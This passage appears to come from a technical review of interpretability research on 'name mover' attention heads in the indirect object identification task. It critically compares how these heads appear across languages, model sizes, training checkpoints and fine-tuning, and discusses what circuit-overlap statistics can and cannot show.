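Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to compare those signals across languages. They traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, another multilingual model. The 800 prompts covered four sentence templates and both name orders in each language. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result for BLOOM.

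The traces clustered first by name order and then, within each order, by language. An English BABA prompt was typically closer to a French BABA prompt than to an English ABBA prompt. Some signals that reflect name order must therefore be shared across the languages, while others are specific to one language or a few related ones. Spanish and Portuguese traces mixed more than the rest.

Circuits also tended to differ more between less closely related languages. In mGPT, the distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their difference in syntax (0.83) and their distance in the language family tree (0.88). Four languages give only six pairs, however, and Franco and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were similar (0.80 and 0.84), but the traces clustered by language without first dividing by name order.

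Some of the clustering by language may come from vocabulary instead of grammar. Prompts in one language share words such as "and" and "to", and Pythia-160m's traces clustered by wording even when every prompt was in English. The clustering is also based on whole circuits, so it does not show whether the language-specific signals reach the name movers directly or only affect earlier heads.

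## Do larger models have name mover heads?

Larger models do have name mover heads, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is more than 20 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Researchers have found heads that copy names in GPT-2 Large and XL and in Pythia models up to that size, though in the larger models the copying is spread across more heads. The evidence is less complete for newer families such as OLMo, Qwen and Llama. Several studies report heads that attend like name movers or do related copying, but apparently nobody has published the full set of tests for any of these families.

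### Names and colors in GPT-2 Large and XL

After studying GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues ran a preliminary test on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. They traced only the last step of each circuit, ranking heads by their direct effect on the answer. They then compared the ten strongest heads in the names task with the ten strongest in the colors task.

| Model | Attention heads | Shared among the top ten | Expected by chance |
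|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0 | 0.08 |

The chance figures are the expected overlap between two random sets of ten heads (10 × 10 / 720 for GPT-2 Large). The five heads shared in that model are far more than expected by chance, and all five (21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17) act as movers on both tasks. By the same measure, GPT-2 XL shows no reuse.

Merullo and colleagues also checked what XL's top ten IOI heads do on the color prompts. Four of them (35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4) still act as movers and copy colors, but at least ten other heads matter more for the answer. Head 39.9 is a negative mover on both tasks. The researchers did not report whether XL's top color heads also copy names.

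Their explanation is that a larger model has more "paths" through it, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads, even if the heads have the same function. Suppose XL had 40 equally good movers and each task's top ten were a random draw from them. The two lists would share 2.5 heads on average, and none only about 4% of the time. With 100 such movers, they would share none about a third of the time. The number of movers can therefore explain the result only if XL has a great many of them.

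Partial specialization would also explain it, with some movers working better on names and others on colors. The heads' positions fit this idea, since half of XL's top color heads are in layer 29 or earlier, compared with only one of its top IOI heads.

### How the Pythia study found its circuits

In July 2024, Tigges and colleagues made a broader comparison using the Pythia models, which all learned from the same dataset, so differences between sizes are unlikely to come from the training text. They paired each of 70 IOI prompts with a corrupted version in which the other name repeats. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" became "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John".

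The direct way to find a circuit is to corrupt the model's connections one at a time and measure the damage, but the number of runs grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues instead used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the damage for every connection in a fixed number of runs. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted prompt, and record how much each component's output differs between them.
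2. For each connection, compute how steeply the model's error on the task responds to a small change there. Do this at several mixtures of the two prompts and take the average slope.
3. Multiply the difference from step 1 by the average slope. The result estimates how much the error would change if that connection carried the corrupted value.

Suppose a component's output changes by 4 units, and the error rises by 0.1 per unit at the original prompt, 0.5 halfway and 0.3 near the corrupted prompt. The average slope is 0.3, so the estimated damage is 1.2. Using only the first slope would give 0.4 and make the connection look unimportant.

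Tigges and colleagues then kept the connections with the largest scores and searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the full model's performance, considering up to 5% of all connections. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) later compared circuit-finding methods and found that attribution methods, the group that includes EAP-IG, were among the best.

The researchers labeled the heads separately, using path patching and tests of behavior, because a list of connections does not show what the heads do. They counted a head as a name mover if it directly affected the answer and its copy score passed the study's lenient 10% threshold.

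The test for inhibition heads was more demanding. Removing a head's position signal had to reduce the logit difference through the name movers, lower their attention to the correct name and raise their attention to the repeated one. Passing this test shows that a head influences where the name movers attend, which also strengthens the case that the heads it influences are name movers.

### Pythia from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

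Tigges and colleagues checked the IOI circuit in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it does not learn the task, and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because of the computation they would have required.

Name movers, inhibition heads and copy suppression heads were active at every model size tested. Name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the heads' total direct effect on the answer. The shares for the two earlier steps, from repetition to inhibition and from inhibition to copying, were generally above 50%. So most of the algorithm known from GPT-2 Small recurs in a separately trained model family across a large range of sizes. But the 70% figure combines two types of head, so it does not measure how much copying alone contributes to the answer.

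The circuits also differ in several ways. For example, Pythia-160m's circuit has no duplicate token heads, while those in the larger models do. Size probably doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-2 Small is slightly smaller than Pythia-160m and has three. Pythia-160m can still detect the repeated name with its induction heads.

Copy suppression heads improve performance in Pythia but reduce it in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia, both names are already likely predictions before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium behaves similarly.

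Circuits also grow with the model. Across the Pythia models, the number of components in the IOI circuit correlated with model size at 0.72, and the correlations for three other tasks ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. These correlations come from only a few models and use averages over all of training, including early checkpoints where the model could not yet do the task and its circuit meant little. The direction is still plausible. Tigges and colleagues observed that as models grow, more heads take on the same role, and heads do not necessarily become more specialized. This agrees with the "more paths" account of GPT-2 XL, and it means that a list of three name movers, as in GPT-2 Small, would probably leave out much of the copying in a larger model.

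A model with more movers does not necessarily reuse them less. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in a copying task were and looked for heads that stayed in the circuit at every word frequency. In every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, heads that attend from the final position to the answer were strongly overrepresented among these shared heads. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with this attention pattern were shared. That model is nearly as large as GPT-2 XL, whose top ten heads changed completely between names and colors. The results may differ because replacing common words with rare ones is a much smaller change than replacing names with colors. Ordinary induction heads can also have this attention pattern, so the 25 heads are not necessarily name movers.

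None of these studies matches individual heads between sizes, and such a match would be hard to find. When Bali and colleagues retrained models from different random starts, heads in the middle layers matched less well in deeper models, while the first and last layers were more stable. Name movers tend to be fairly late in the network (layers 9 and 10 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and layers 35 to 39 of 48 for the four confirmed in XL), so they may be easier to match than the inhibition heads before them. But Bali and colleagues only tested models with at most 12 layers.

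### OLMo, OLMoE and another look at Pythia

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) reached a less favorable conclusion after comparing three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMo and OLMoE are open models trained on different data than Pythia. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

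Xu looked for name movers by their attention alone. For each head, Xu divided the attention from the final position to the correct name by the attention to whichever mention of the repeated name received more. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary", 0.1 to the first "John" and 0.05 to the second scores 6. All three models have heads with this pattern. The highest scores were 19.9 for head 13.1 of Pythia, 7.7 for head 12.14 of OLMoE and 4.3 for head 12.9 of OLMo.

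To test whether the heads matter, Xu ablated each model's top five together and compared the result with ablating ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. Xu did the same for the five heads that attended most clearly to the repeated name. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation for the random sets in parentheses.

| Model | Right answers, intact | Without five name mover candidates | Without five heads that attend to the repeated name |
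|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 (random: +2.7 ± 4.0) | −33 (random: −4.4 ± 7.3) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 (random: −9.6 ± 8.8) | −32 (random: −6.6 ± 9.3) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 (random: −0.5 ± 5.1) | +1 (random: −10.6 ± 13.5) |

Xu concludes that the name mover candidates are the main cause of the behavior in OLMoE and a partial cause in OLMo, but that in Pythia they have the right attention pattern without causing the answer. In Pythia, removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy the most, by 82 points.

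The result for OLMoE is solid, since the loss is more than three standard deviations above the average for random heads. The result for OLMo is weaker than "partial" suggests, because the loss is within one standard deviation of the average for random heads.

For Pythia, Xu's own data give reason not to dismiss the candidates. Removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name caused a drop of 53 points, about 20 more than removing only the repeated-name heads. It also reversed the model's preference, as the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47. The candidates evidently can affect the answer, but other heads compensate when only the candidates are removed, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. An ablation without path patching can therefore easily miss a name mover.

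Xu's accuracy figures also depend on more than the choice between the names, because an answer counts as right only if the right name outranks every other word. OLMoE ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts some other word, such as a function word, outranks both. When Xu removed the heads that attend to the repeated name, OLMoE's accuracy barely changed, but the logit difference, which most IOI studies use as their measure, fell sharply from 3.95 to 0.95.

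It is also unclear what kind of heads they are, because both inhibition heads and copy suppression heads can attend from the final position to the repeated name. Xu's selection does not separate the two, so it cannot establish whether OLMo or OLMoE connects inhibition to copying as GPT-2 Small does.

Xu's setup may have a problem. Xu reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts and so does not solve the task, but Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on their prompts, and Mueller and colleagues found that the model produced the right name 92% of the time. Xu's prompts must differ in a way that affects this model, and they might affect the larger models too.

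Mueller and colleagues' results also show that larger models do not necessarily do better on IOI. Qwen2.5-0.5B produced the right name 99% of the time, Gemma-2 2B 83% and Llama-3.1-8B 71%. The lower scores may be partly because the models sometimes continued with a word other than a name, as OLMoE did. The benchmark measures how well different methods find circuits and does not assign roles to the heads in these models.

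### Qwen2.5 and grouped-query attention

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, which changes what it means to remove a head. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, every head has its own queries, keys and values. With grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, each layer has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

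In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and argued that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in very few heads. Venkatesh scored each head by how much removing it lowered the logit difference on 20 IOI sentences, then removed heads in order of damage until 80% of the behavior was gone.

| Model | Logit difference, intact | Most damaging head to remove | Removals needed |
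|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 8.9 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 12.8 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 16.30 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 23.0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the Qwen models, each removal zeroes a shared set of values and so disables six or seven heads at once. The five most damaging "heads" in each Qwen model all belong to one group, so they are in effect a single ablation listed five times. The fourth column is therefore not a count of name movers, and part of the difference between the families comes from how much of the model each removal disables.

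The most damaging heads in the two larger Qwen models also cannot be name movers in the original sense. They are in layer 0, where a head reads only the vectors of individual tokens. No earlier head has compared the two mentions of "John", so the query at the final "to" doesn't contain information about which name repeats. Like the one-layer toy model, a layer-0 head could copy names but would have no basis for choosing the right one.

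These heads are more likely to do general work that the rest of the network depends on. When Venkatesh removed the attention heads in layer 0, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 97% of its accuracy on factual questions and Qwen2.5-7B lost 93%. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar "universal heads" in the first or second layer of several Llama models and two Qwen models. Removing them damaged many unrelated abilities and often made the model repeat itself. One of them, head 0.31 of Llama-3.1-8B, attended almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text.

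The group in Qwen2.5-0.5B is a better candidate. It is in layer 23, the last layer, so its output can reach the answer only directly or through the final MLP. Removing it changed the logit difference from 0.39 to −0.15, so the model then preferred the wrong name. Removing name movers would have this effect, but so would removing heads that suppress the repeated name. Venkatesh did not report where these heads attend on IOI prompts or what they write. The same evidence is missing for head 16.30 of Pythia-6.9B, a model that Tigges and colleagues left out. That head is halfway through the network and could just as well influence which name later heads copy as copy the name itself.

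It is unclear whether grouped-query attention causes the concentration, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Researchers can still test individual query heads that share keys and values, since each can attend to a different token and has its own weights for writing to the residual stream. They could compute a head's copy score and patch its output separately from the rest of the group.

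### Copying heads in Llama and other recent models

Studies of other kinds of copying give indirect evidence about larger models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes two types of copying head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b and several other models. Token copiers reproduce a text one token at a time, while concept copiers attend to the last token of a word and copy the whole word. IOI prompts use only names that fit in one token, but a larger model asked to copy a longer name might use both types of head.

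The paper tested whether heads that cause each type of copying also attend in the expected way. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between causal and attention scores was 0.63 for token copiers and 0.44 for concept copiers. The correlations were significant in all the models studied. Some heads, such as 11.2, do both types of copying. Like name mover heads, these heads attend to a word and help reproduce it, but the tests did not include a choice between two names.

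*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) looked for the same two types of head in models that have to keep using the right pronoun for a person. In most of the models, disabling the 100 strongest concept-copying heads at the final position greatly reduced accuracy, while disabling 100 random heads had almost no effect. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, because disabling the selected heads had no more effect than disabling random ones. This suggests that this model spreads copying over many more heads. Llama-3.1-8B also uses grouped-query attention, so that design does not always concentrate copying in a few heads.

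At every model size it studied, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified heads that push the prediction toward the repeated name, which is the wrong answer on IOI. These heads might copy the name they attend to, or they might only respond to the repetition. To find out which, the paper replaced what each head reads at the first mention of the name with what it would read if a different name were there. A head that copies should then favor the new name. From this and other tests, the paper concludes that the heads do copy names, but they copy the one that a name mover on IOI should avoid. Researchers have so far tested the candidate heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5-0.5B mainly by removing them, and the same replacement would help determine what those heads do.

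## When do name mover heads form, and do they keep the job as training goes on?

In the Pythia models, name mover heads form within the first 3% of training, but individual heads don't always keep copying names. One head in Pythia-160m copied names for less than a tenth of training and then stopped, and the model continued to solve indirect object identification (IOI) using other heads. Fine-tuning, a shorter period of further training on new data, has mostly strengthened existing copying heads, unless the new data contradicted the task.

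### From 2 to 8 billion tokens

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in its training on 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues searched for an IOI circuit at each checkpoint and added up the copy scores of its heads, which measure how much each head copies. They then rescaled the totals so that each model's curve showed how copying grew over its own training.

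By this measure, name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size studied, during or just before the model learns IOI. Copy suppression heads appear in the same period, though at varying speeds. In most models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens.

The spacing of the checkpoints makes it hard to determine the order of events more precisely. After the first 1,000 training steps, checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only about four fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. If the name movers formed half a billion tokens before the model could solve the task, both changes would probably first appear at the same checkpoint.

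The rescaled total also doesn't show how many heads contribute. One head with a copy score of 90% counts the same as three heads with 30% each, and a model with ten name movers can have the same curve as a model with one. The total also leaves out where the heads attend and how strongly they write, so it can fall while their effect on the answer grows. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this happens with successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The total for these heads declines later in training, but performance on the greater-than task does not. The paper describes the curves inconsistently, in one place as sums over the circuit and in another as the top head of each model.

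Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learn IOI fastest, while the larger ones, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learn it at about the pace of Pythia-160m. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how quickly the necessary heads form may explain why the larger models are not faster. They did not trace circuits in the two largest models, so they could not check whether name movers form late there.

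### How head 4.6 lost the job

Head 4.6 of Pythia-160m began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. The model's main successor head, 5.9, similarly lost that role near the end of training, as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head.

The published curves do not show what happened inside head 4.6. Its output-value matrix may have stopped copying names. Or the head may have kept copying them after the automated search dropped it from the circuit, if Tigges and colleagues scored individual heads only while they belonged to the circuit, as they did for the totals.

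Such a change could mean that the model had switched to a different method. To find out, Tigges and colleagues tracked the path-patching shares for the circuit's three steps across checkpoints.

| Step | Heads counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying affects the answer | Name movers and copy suppression heads | Direct effect of all heads on the logit difference | Above 70% |
| Inhibition affects copying | Inhibition heads | Effect of all heads on the name movers | Generally above 50% |
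| Repetition affects inhibition | Induction and duplicate token heads | Effect of all heads on the inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

They classified the heads anew at each checkpoint, so a share can stay high even if all the heads contributing to it change. They tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after the circuit had formed and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The shares stayed roughly level, with no sharp change when individual heads lost their roles. This is good evidence that the models kept using the same general algorithm even as the heads carrying it out changed.

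The first share could stay the same even if the model changed how it reaches the answer, because the share combines two types of head. Suppose name movers contribute 1.2 to the logit difference, copy suppression heads 0.6 and other heads 0.5. The share is 1.8 / 2.3, or 78%. If the name movers' contribution fell to 0.6 and the copy suppression heads' contribution rose to 1.2, the share would still be 78%, but the model would now rely mainly on lowering the wrong name's logit.

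### A shifting list of components

The set of components in the circuit also changes during training. Tigges and colleagues compared each checkpoint's circuit with the earlier ones by Jaccard similarity, averaging each value with the previous one to smooth out short-term changes. Larger models had higher similarity and fewer sharp drops than Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m.

They also compared each circuit with the one at the end of training. The similarity rose over time, but components kept entering and leaving the circuit between checkpoints. Similarity rose more smoothly in a weighted comparison of the connections, perhaps because many of the changes involved minor parts of the circuit.

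Some of this turnover may come from the search method, because a component near the cutoff can drop out after a tiny change in its score. The Jaccard figures therefore probably overstate how much the computation changes. Head 4.6 is stronger evidence of turnover because it involves a specific behavior.

### Self-repair and frequency of use

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, the kind of compensation seen with GPT-2 Small's backup heads, may explain why performance holds when a head changes its role. If similar heads in Pythia-160m compensated for head 4.6 as it weakened, the model would make few extra errors, so training would do little to restore head 4.6.

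Another head may instead have learned to copy names first, leaving head 4.6 free to change. Researchers could determine the order by checking whether the replacement heads' direct effects were already large just before 30 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues left the mechanism to future work.

To explain the similar timing across model sizes, Tigges and colleagues point to the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. All Pythia models learned from the same data, so they would need name copying equally often and should learn it at about the same time. This fits the results, but they did not measure how often the training text requires name copying. A direct test would be to train models on text with fewer repeated names and see whether name movers form later. Frequency alone also doesn't explain why the two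 largest models learn IOI more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

### What repeated training runs add

The study covers one model family, with one training run per size and the data in the same order each time. The timing could therefore depend partly on that order, and what happened to head 4.6 might not happen in another run.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 further Pythia runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run started from different random weights and used a different shuffle of the text. Across tasks and runs, accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Only two runs were outliers in final accuracy, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in their training loss.

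So early learning follows a similar schedule when the data order changes, which makes it more likely that name movers do too. But van der Wal and colleagues did not look for name movers themselves, and they cite the Pythia circuit study for the timing of these heads. The new runs include 160- and 410-million-parameter models with the full set of checkpoints, so researchers could use them to test how often a name mover loses its role.

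Trott used these runs to study a simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token. They appeared after about 2 billion tokens in every run, and somewhat earlier in larger models. One curve fitted to all runs and sizes explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the top head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more between runs than their timing did. If name movers behave the same way, they would form at about the same time in a new run but in different positions.

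Training choices may also affect how much the positions vary. In small GPT-style models, Bali and colleagues found that attention heads matched much better between runs when training included weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large. In the deeper layers, the heads that matched poorly tended to matter more than others in their layer, so an important head in one run may have no close match in another. These results concern attention heads in general, not name movers specifically.

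### When a head loses its role but still matters

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu counted a head as an induction head if the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token received at least 50 times as much of its attention as other tokens did on average.

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all learned induction early, but the heads performing it changed. The Jaccard similarity between the first and final sets of induction heads was only 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the difference came entirely from heads that joined late, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong early heads. Turnover after a skill has formed therefore also occurs in heads other than name movers and in models outside the Pythia family.

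Xu then removed heads that had lost the induction pattern, to see whether they still contributed. The result depended on what the heads had become. Three heads in Pythia had turned into attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token. Removing them soon after the circuit formed lowered accuracy on a synthetic induction task by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it.

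In OLMoE, head 6.1 had become a duplicate token head and no longer met the definition of an induction head. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss for a model that by then was right only about 4 to 5% of the time. Detecting the earlier copy of a token is part of induction, so the head was still part of the circuit but had a different role. Head 4.6 of Pythia-160m could likewise have stopped copying names and still helped with IOI in another way. Ablating it after 30 billion tokens of training would help to show whether it still contributed.

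Head 12.8 of OLMo, one of Xu's late-forming induction heads, may also be a name mover. Xu selected it as one of five candidates because it attended to the right name on IOI. In the training study, it showed no induction behavior early on and became an induction head only late in a run of about 3 trillion tokens. Xu did not track its behavior on IOI, so it may have attended to names much earlier. Each of the three models also comes from a single run, so any one head could develop differently in another.

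### Fine-tuning on other tasks

Researchers can use fine-tuning to test whether heads keep their roles when the training data change. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which a model tracks objects in boxes. The prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the model then has to say what one box contains.

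They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. At its last step, "value fetcher" heads attend to the right object and pass it to the final position, much as name movers do with a name. Earlier heads guide them, mainly by passing on the object's position. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing all other heads' outputs with averages.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
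|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights adjusted | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero, so the original heads still account for much of the performance, though not all of it in the two arithmetic models. When Prakash and colleagues traced those models' own circuits, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads had the same functions as the original ones.

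To find out which step had improved, the researchers ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and replaced the output of selected heads in Llama-7B with the output from the fine-tuned model. Replacing only the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the arithmetic models. The copying step therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although part of it may come from better position information reaching these heads. Prakash and colleagues studied only the box task, so it is unknown whether the value fetchers also copy names on IOI.

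### Fine-tuning on IOI itself

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on IOI sentences to test the original name movers. After three passes through the data, the average logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6. Name mover 9.9 attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct one more strongly. Head 10.10, a backup name mover in the original model, became a regular one, and its contribution to the logit difference grew from 0.4 to 1.8.

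The negative name movers also grew stronger, even after 100 passes, although they lower the score of the right name. Training on a task can evidently strengthen heads that work against the right answer as well as those that help.

Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sentences with wrong endings. In one version, the final name was a random one that was not earlier in the sentence. The name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the inhibition heads began to steer them away from both names. After three passes, "Mary" had a logit of 21.7 on a sample prompt, barely ahead of "Elizabeth" at 21.4, which was not in the prompt.

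In the other version, the sentences ended with the repeated name. Within five passes, the logit difference fell to −11.1. Head 9.9 now raised the score of the repeated name and lowered that of the right one, while the negative name movers began to suppress the repeated name. So enough contrary data can reverse the heads' roles.

After the researchers fine-tuned the corrupted models on correct sentences, head 9.9 became a name mover again, stronger than before. This recovery suggests that the corrupted training left much of the original circuit intact. It is consistent with the turnover in Pythia-160m, because a few passes over IOI sentences change a model far less than training on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text.

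### Models that learn nothing but IOI

Name movers in GPT-2 Small and Pythia formed while the models were learning to predict ordinary text. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (October 2025) instead trained tiny models on IOI alone, in a symbolic form with six names. Each prompt has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model has to give the name that was not repeated. A model with one layer and one head could not choose between the two names. Adding a second head, without adding parameters, raised accuracy to 100%.

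The two heads divide the work differently from those in GPT-2 Small. The first, "additive" head attends to both of the opening names and raises the scores of both. The second, "contrastive" head attends to the repeated mention and to the name that does not repeat. It mainly raises the score of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one. If a stands for the right name's direction in the residual stream and b for the wrong one's, the combined output is roughly

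(a + b) + (a − b) = 2a

For example, the additive head might add 3 to both names' logits, while the contrastive head adds 2 to the correct name's logit and subtracts 2 from the wrong name's, for totals of 5 and 1. The heads' actual roles are less separate, because the contrastive head's output also has a component that favors both names.

In this solution, the repeated name always appears in the same place, so a head can locate it by position and subtract it. The model therefore doesn't need one head to find the repeated name and another to steer a mover away from it. A version trained without position information reached only about 70% accuracy, and both of its heads attended mostly to the right name, as name movers do.

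A two-layer model with one head per layer behaved more like GPT-2 Small. Accuracy fell by nearly 100% when the researcher removed the first head's output from the second head's queries, by 93% when it was removed from the values, and by 27% when it was removed from the keys. The second head's attention therefore depended on the first head, as the attention of GPT-2 Small's name movers depends on the inhibition heads. Unlike those name movers, the second head also depended heavily on the first for the content it passed on.

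The paper argues that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because those models learn many tasks at once. The one-layer model shows that the simplest form of IOI can be solved without selective name movers. However, there are only 60 possible prompts, and every training batch contained all of them, so the model's perfect accuracy does not show that it could handle new names or sentences. In ordinary text, the repeated name can appear almost anywhere, so a head that subtracts whatever name is in one fixed place would often fail. The paper examined only the finished models, so it is unknown when the two heads took on their separate roles.

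Even the one-layer solution contains a head that copies names, but that head does not choose between them. This division between copying and choosing partly resembles the one between name movers and copy suppression heads in Pythia. Some copying seems useful for any solution that has to work with many names. Whether the copying heads themselves attend selectively to the right name depends more on the model and on what else it has to learn.

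## How much does an overlap between two circuits prove?

An overlap shows that two lists of important components share entries, but not that the shared components do the same job on both tasks. Even unrelated tasks can share most of their circuits. The size of an overlap also depends heavily on how researchers choose the components, and two searches on a single task can return mostly different lists. The case that GPT-2 Medium reuses its mover heads therefore rests mainly on what those heads attend to and write, and much less on the 78% overlap between the circuits for names and colors.

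### Taking apart the 78%

The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues report is a Jaccard similarity, the 25 shared heads divided by the 32 that appear in at least one circuit. The IOI circuit has 29 heads and the colors circuit has 28, so the same 25 heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the colors circuit.

| Overlap measured against | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in either circuit (Jaccard) | 25 / 32 | 78% |
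| The IOI circuit | 25 / 29 | 86% |
| The color circuit | 25 / 28 | 89% |
| All heads in either circuit, plus 24 MLPs counted as shared | 49 / 56 | 88% |

The last row is hypothetical, because Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads on these two tasks. It shows how much the measured overlap depends on the choice of components. If both circuits included all 24 of the model's MLPs and shared no heads, their Jaccard similarity would still be 30% (24 of 81 components).

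Chance does not explain the 25 shared heads. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about two on average (29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1), for a Jaccard similarity of about 4%. But a much smaller overlap than 25 would also be unlikely to arise by chance. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) sets out a significance test for such overlaps, based on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Under this test, even moderate Jaccard values are highly significant for two sets of ten heads. By the same calculation, random sets the size of the two GPT-2 Medium circuits would share seven or more heads (a Jaccard similarity of at least 14%) less than 1% of the time.

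Random draws are also an unrealistic baseline, because mover heads are mostly in the later layers and some heads matter for almost any text. If only half of the model's heads were plausible candidates for either circuit, the expected overlap would double to about four heads.

The overlap between largely unrelated tasks is a more useful baseline. The published figures for world capitals and greater-than, 17% to 25%, are not comparable with the 78% because they are percentages of one circuit's size. Converted to Jaccard similarities, they are 7% to 10%. The circuits for names and colors are clearly much more alike than that, although the comparison is still rough because only some of these circuits include MLPs.

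Researchers also need to know the highest overlap their method could measure. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, measured this by splitting the prompts for one task in half and tracing a circuit on each half. In Gemma-3-12B, different grading tasks shared about half or more of their components, and two halves of one task overlapped at least as much. If two halves of the IOI prompts overlapped by 80%, the 78% overlap between names and colors would be close to the maximum, but if they overlapped by 98%, the seven heads that differ would reflect a real difference between the tasks. Merullo and colleagues reported only one circuit for each task, so nobody can tell which case applies.

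Merullo and colleagues also had to choose a cutoff. They kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching because this was the smallest cutoff that included the heads they considered part of both circuits. Their judgment about which heads belonged therefore influenced the number they reported. The rule as described also doesn't fully explain how many heads they found. Two percent of 384 heads is about eight, so three stages would give at most 24 heads per task, not 28 or 29. They acknowledge that the criteria for including a component are not well defined and that they have no exact solution for measuring overlap.

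Merullo and colleagues chose the color task because they knew it from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to require a similar strategy to IOI, selecting an answer from among distractors. This was a sensible way to look for reuse, since a task that requires no copying could hardly show that copying heads are shared. But the 78% overlap is for two tasks that already looked alike, so it doesn't estimate how often GPT-2 Medium reuses the circuit across tasks in general.

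### Removing another task's circuit

In a paper first released in May 2026 and since revised, Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. The tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colors, and two sets of science exam questions. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

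For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept on at least half of its prompts. They did this separately with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). Both methods estimate a component's effect without patching it, but they use different rules to trace influence backward through the model.

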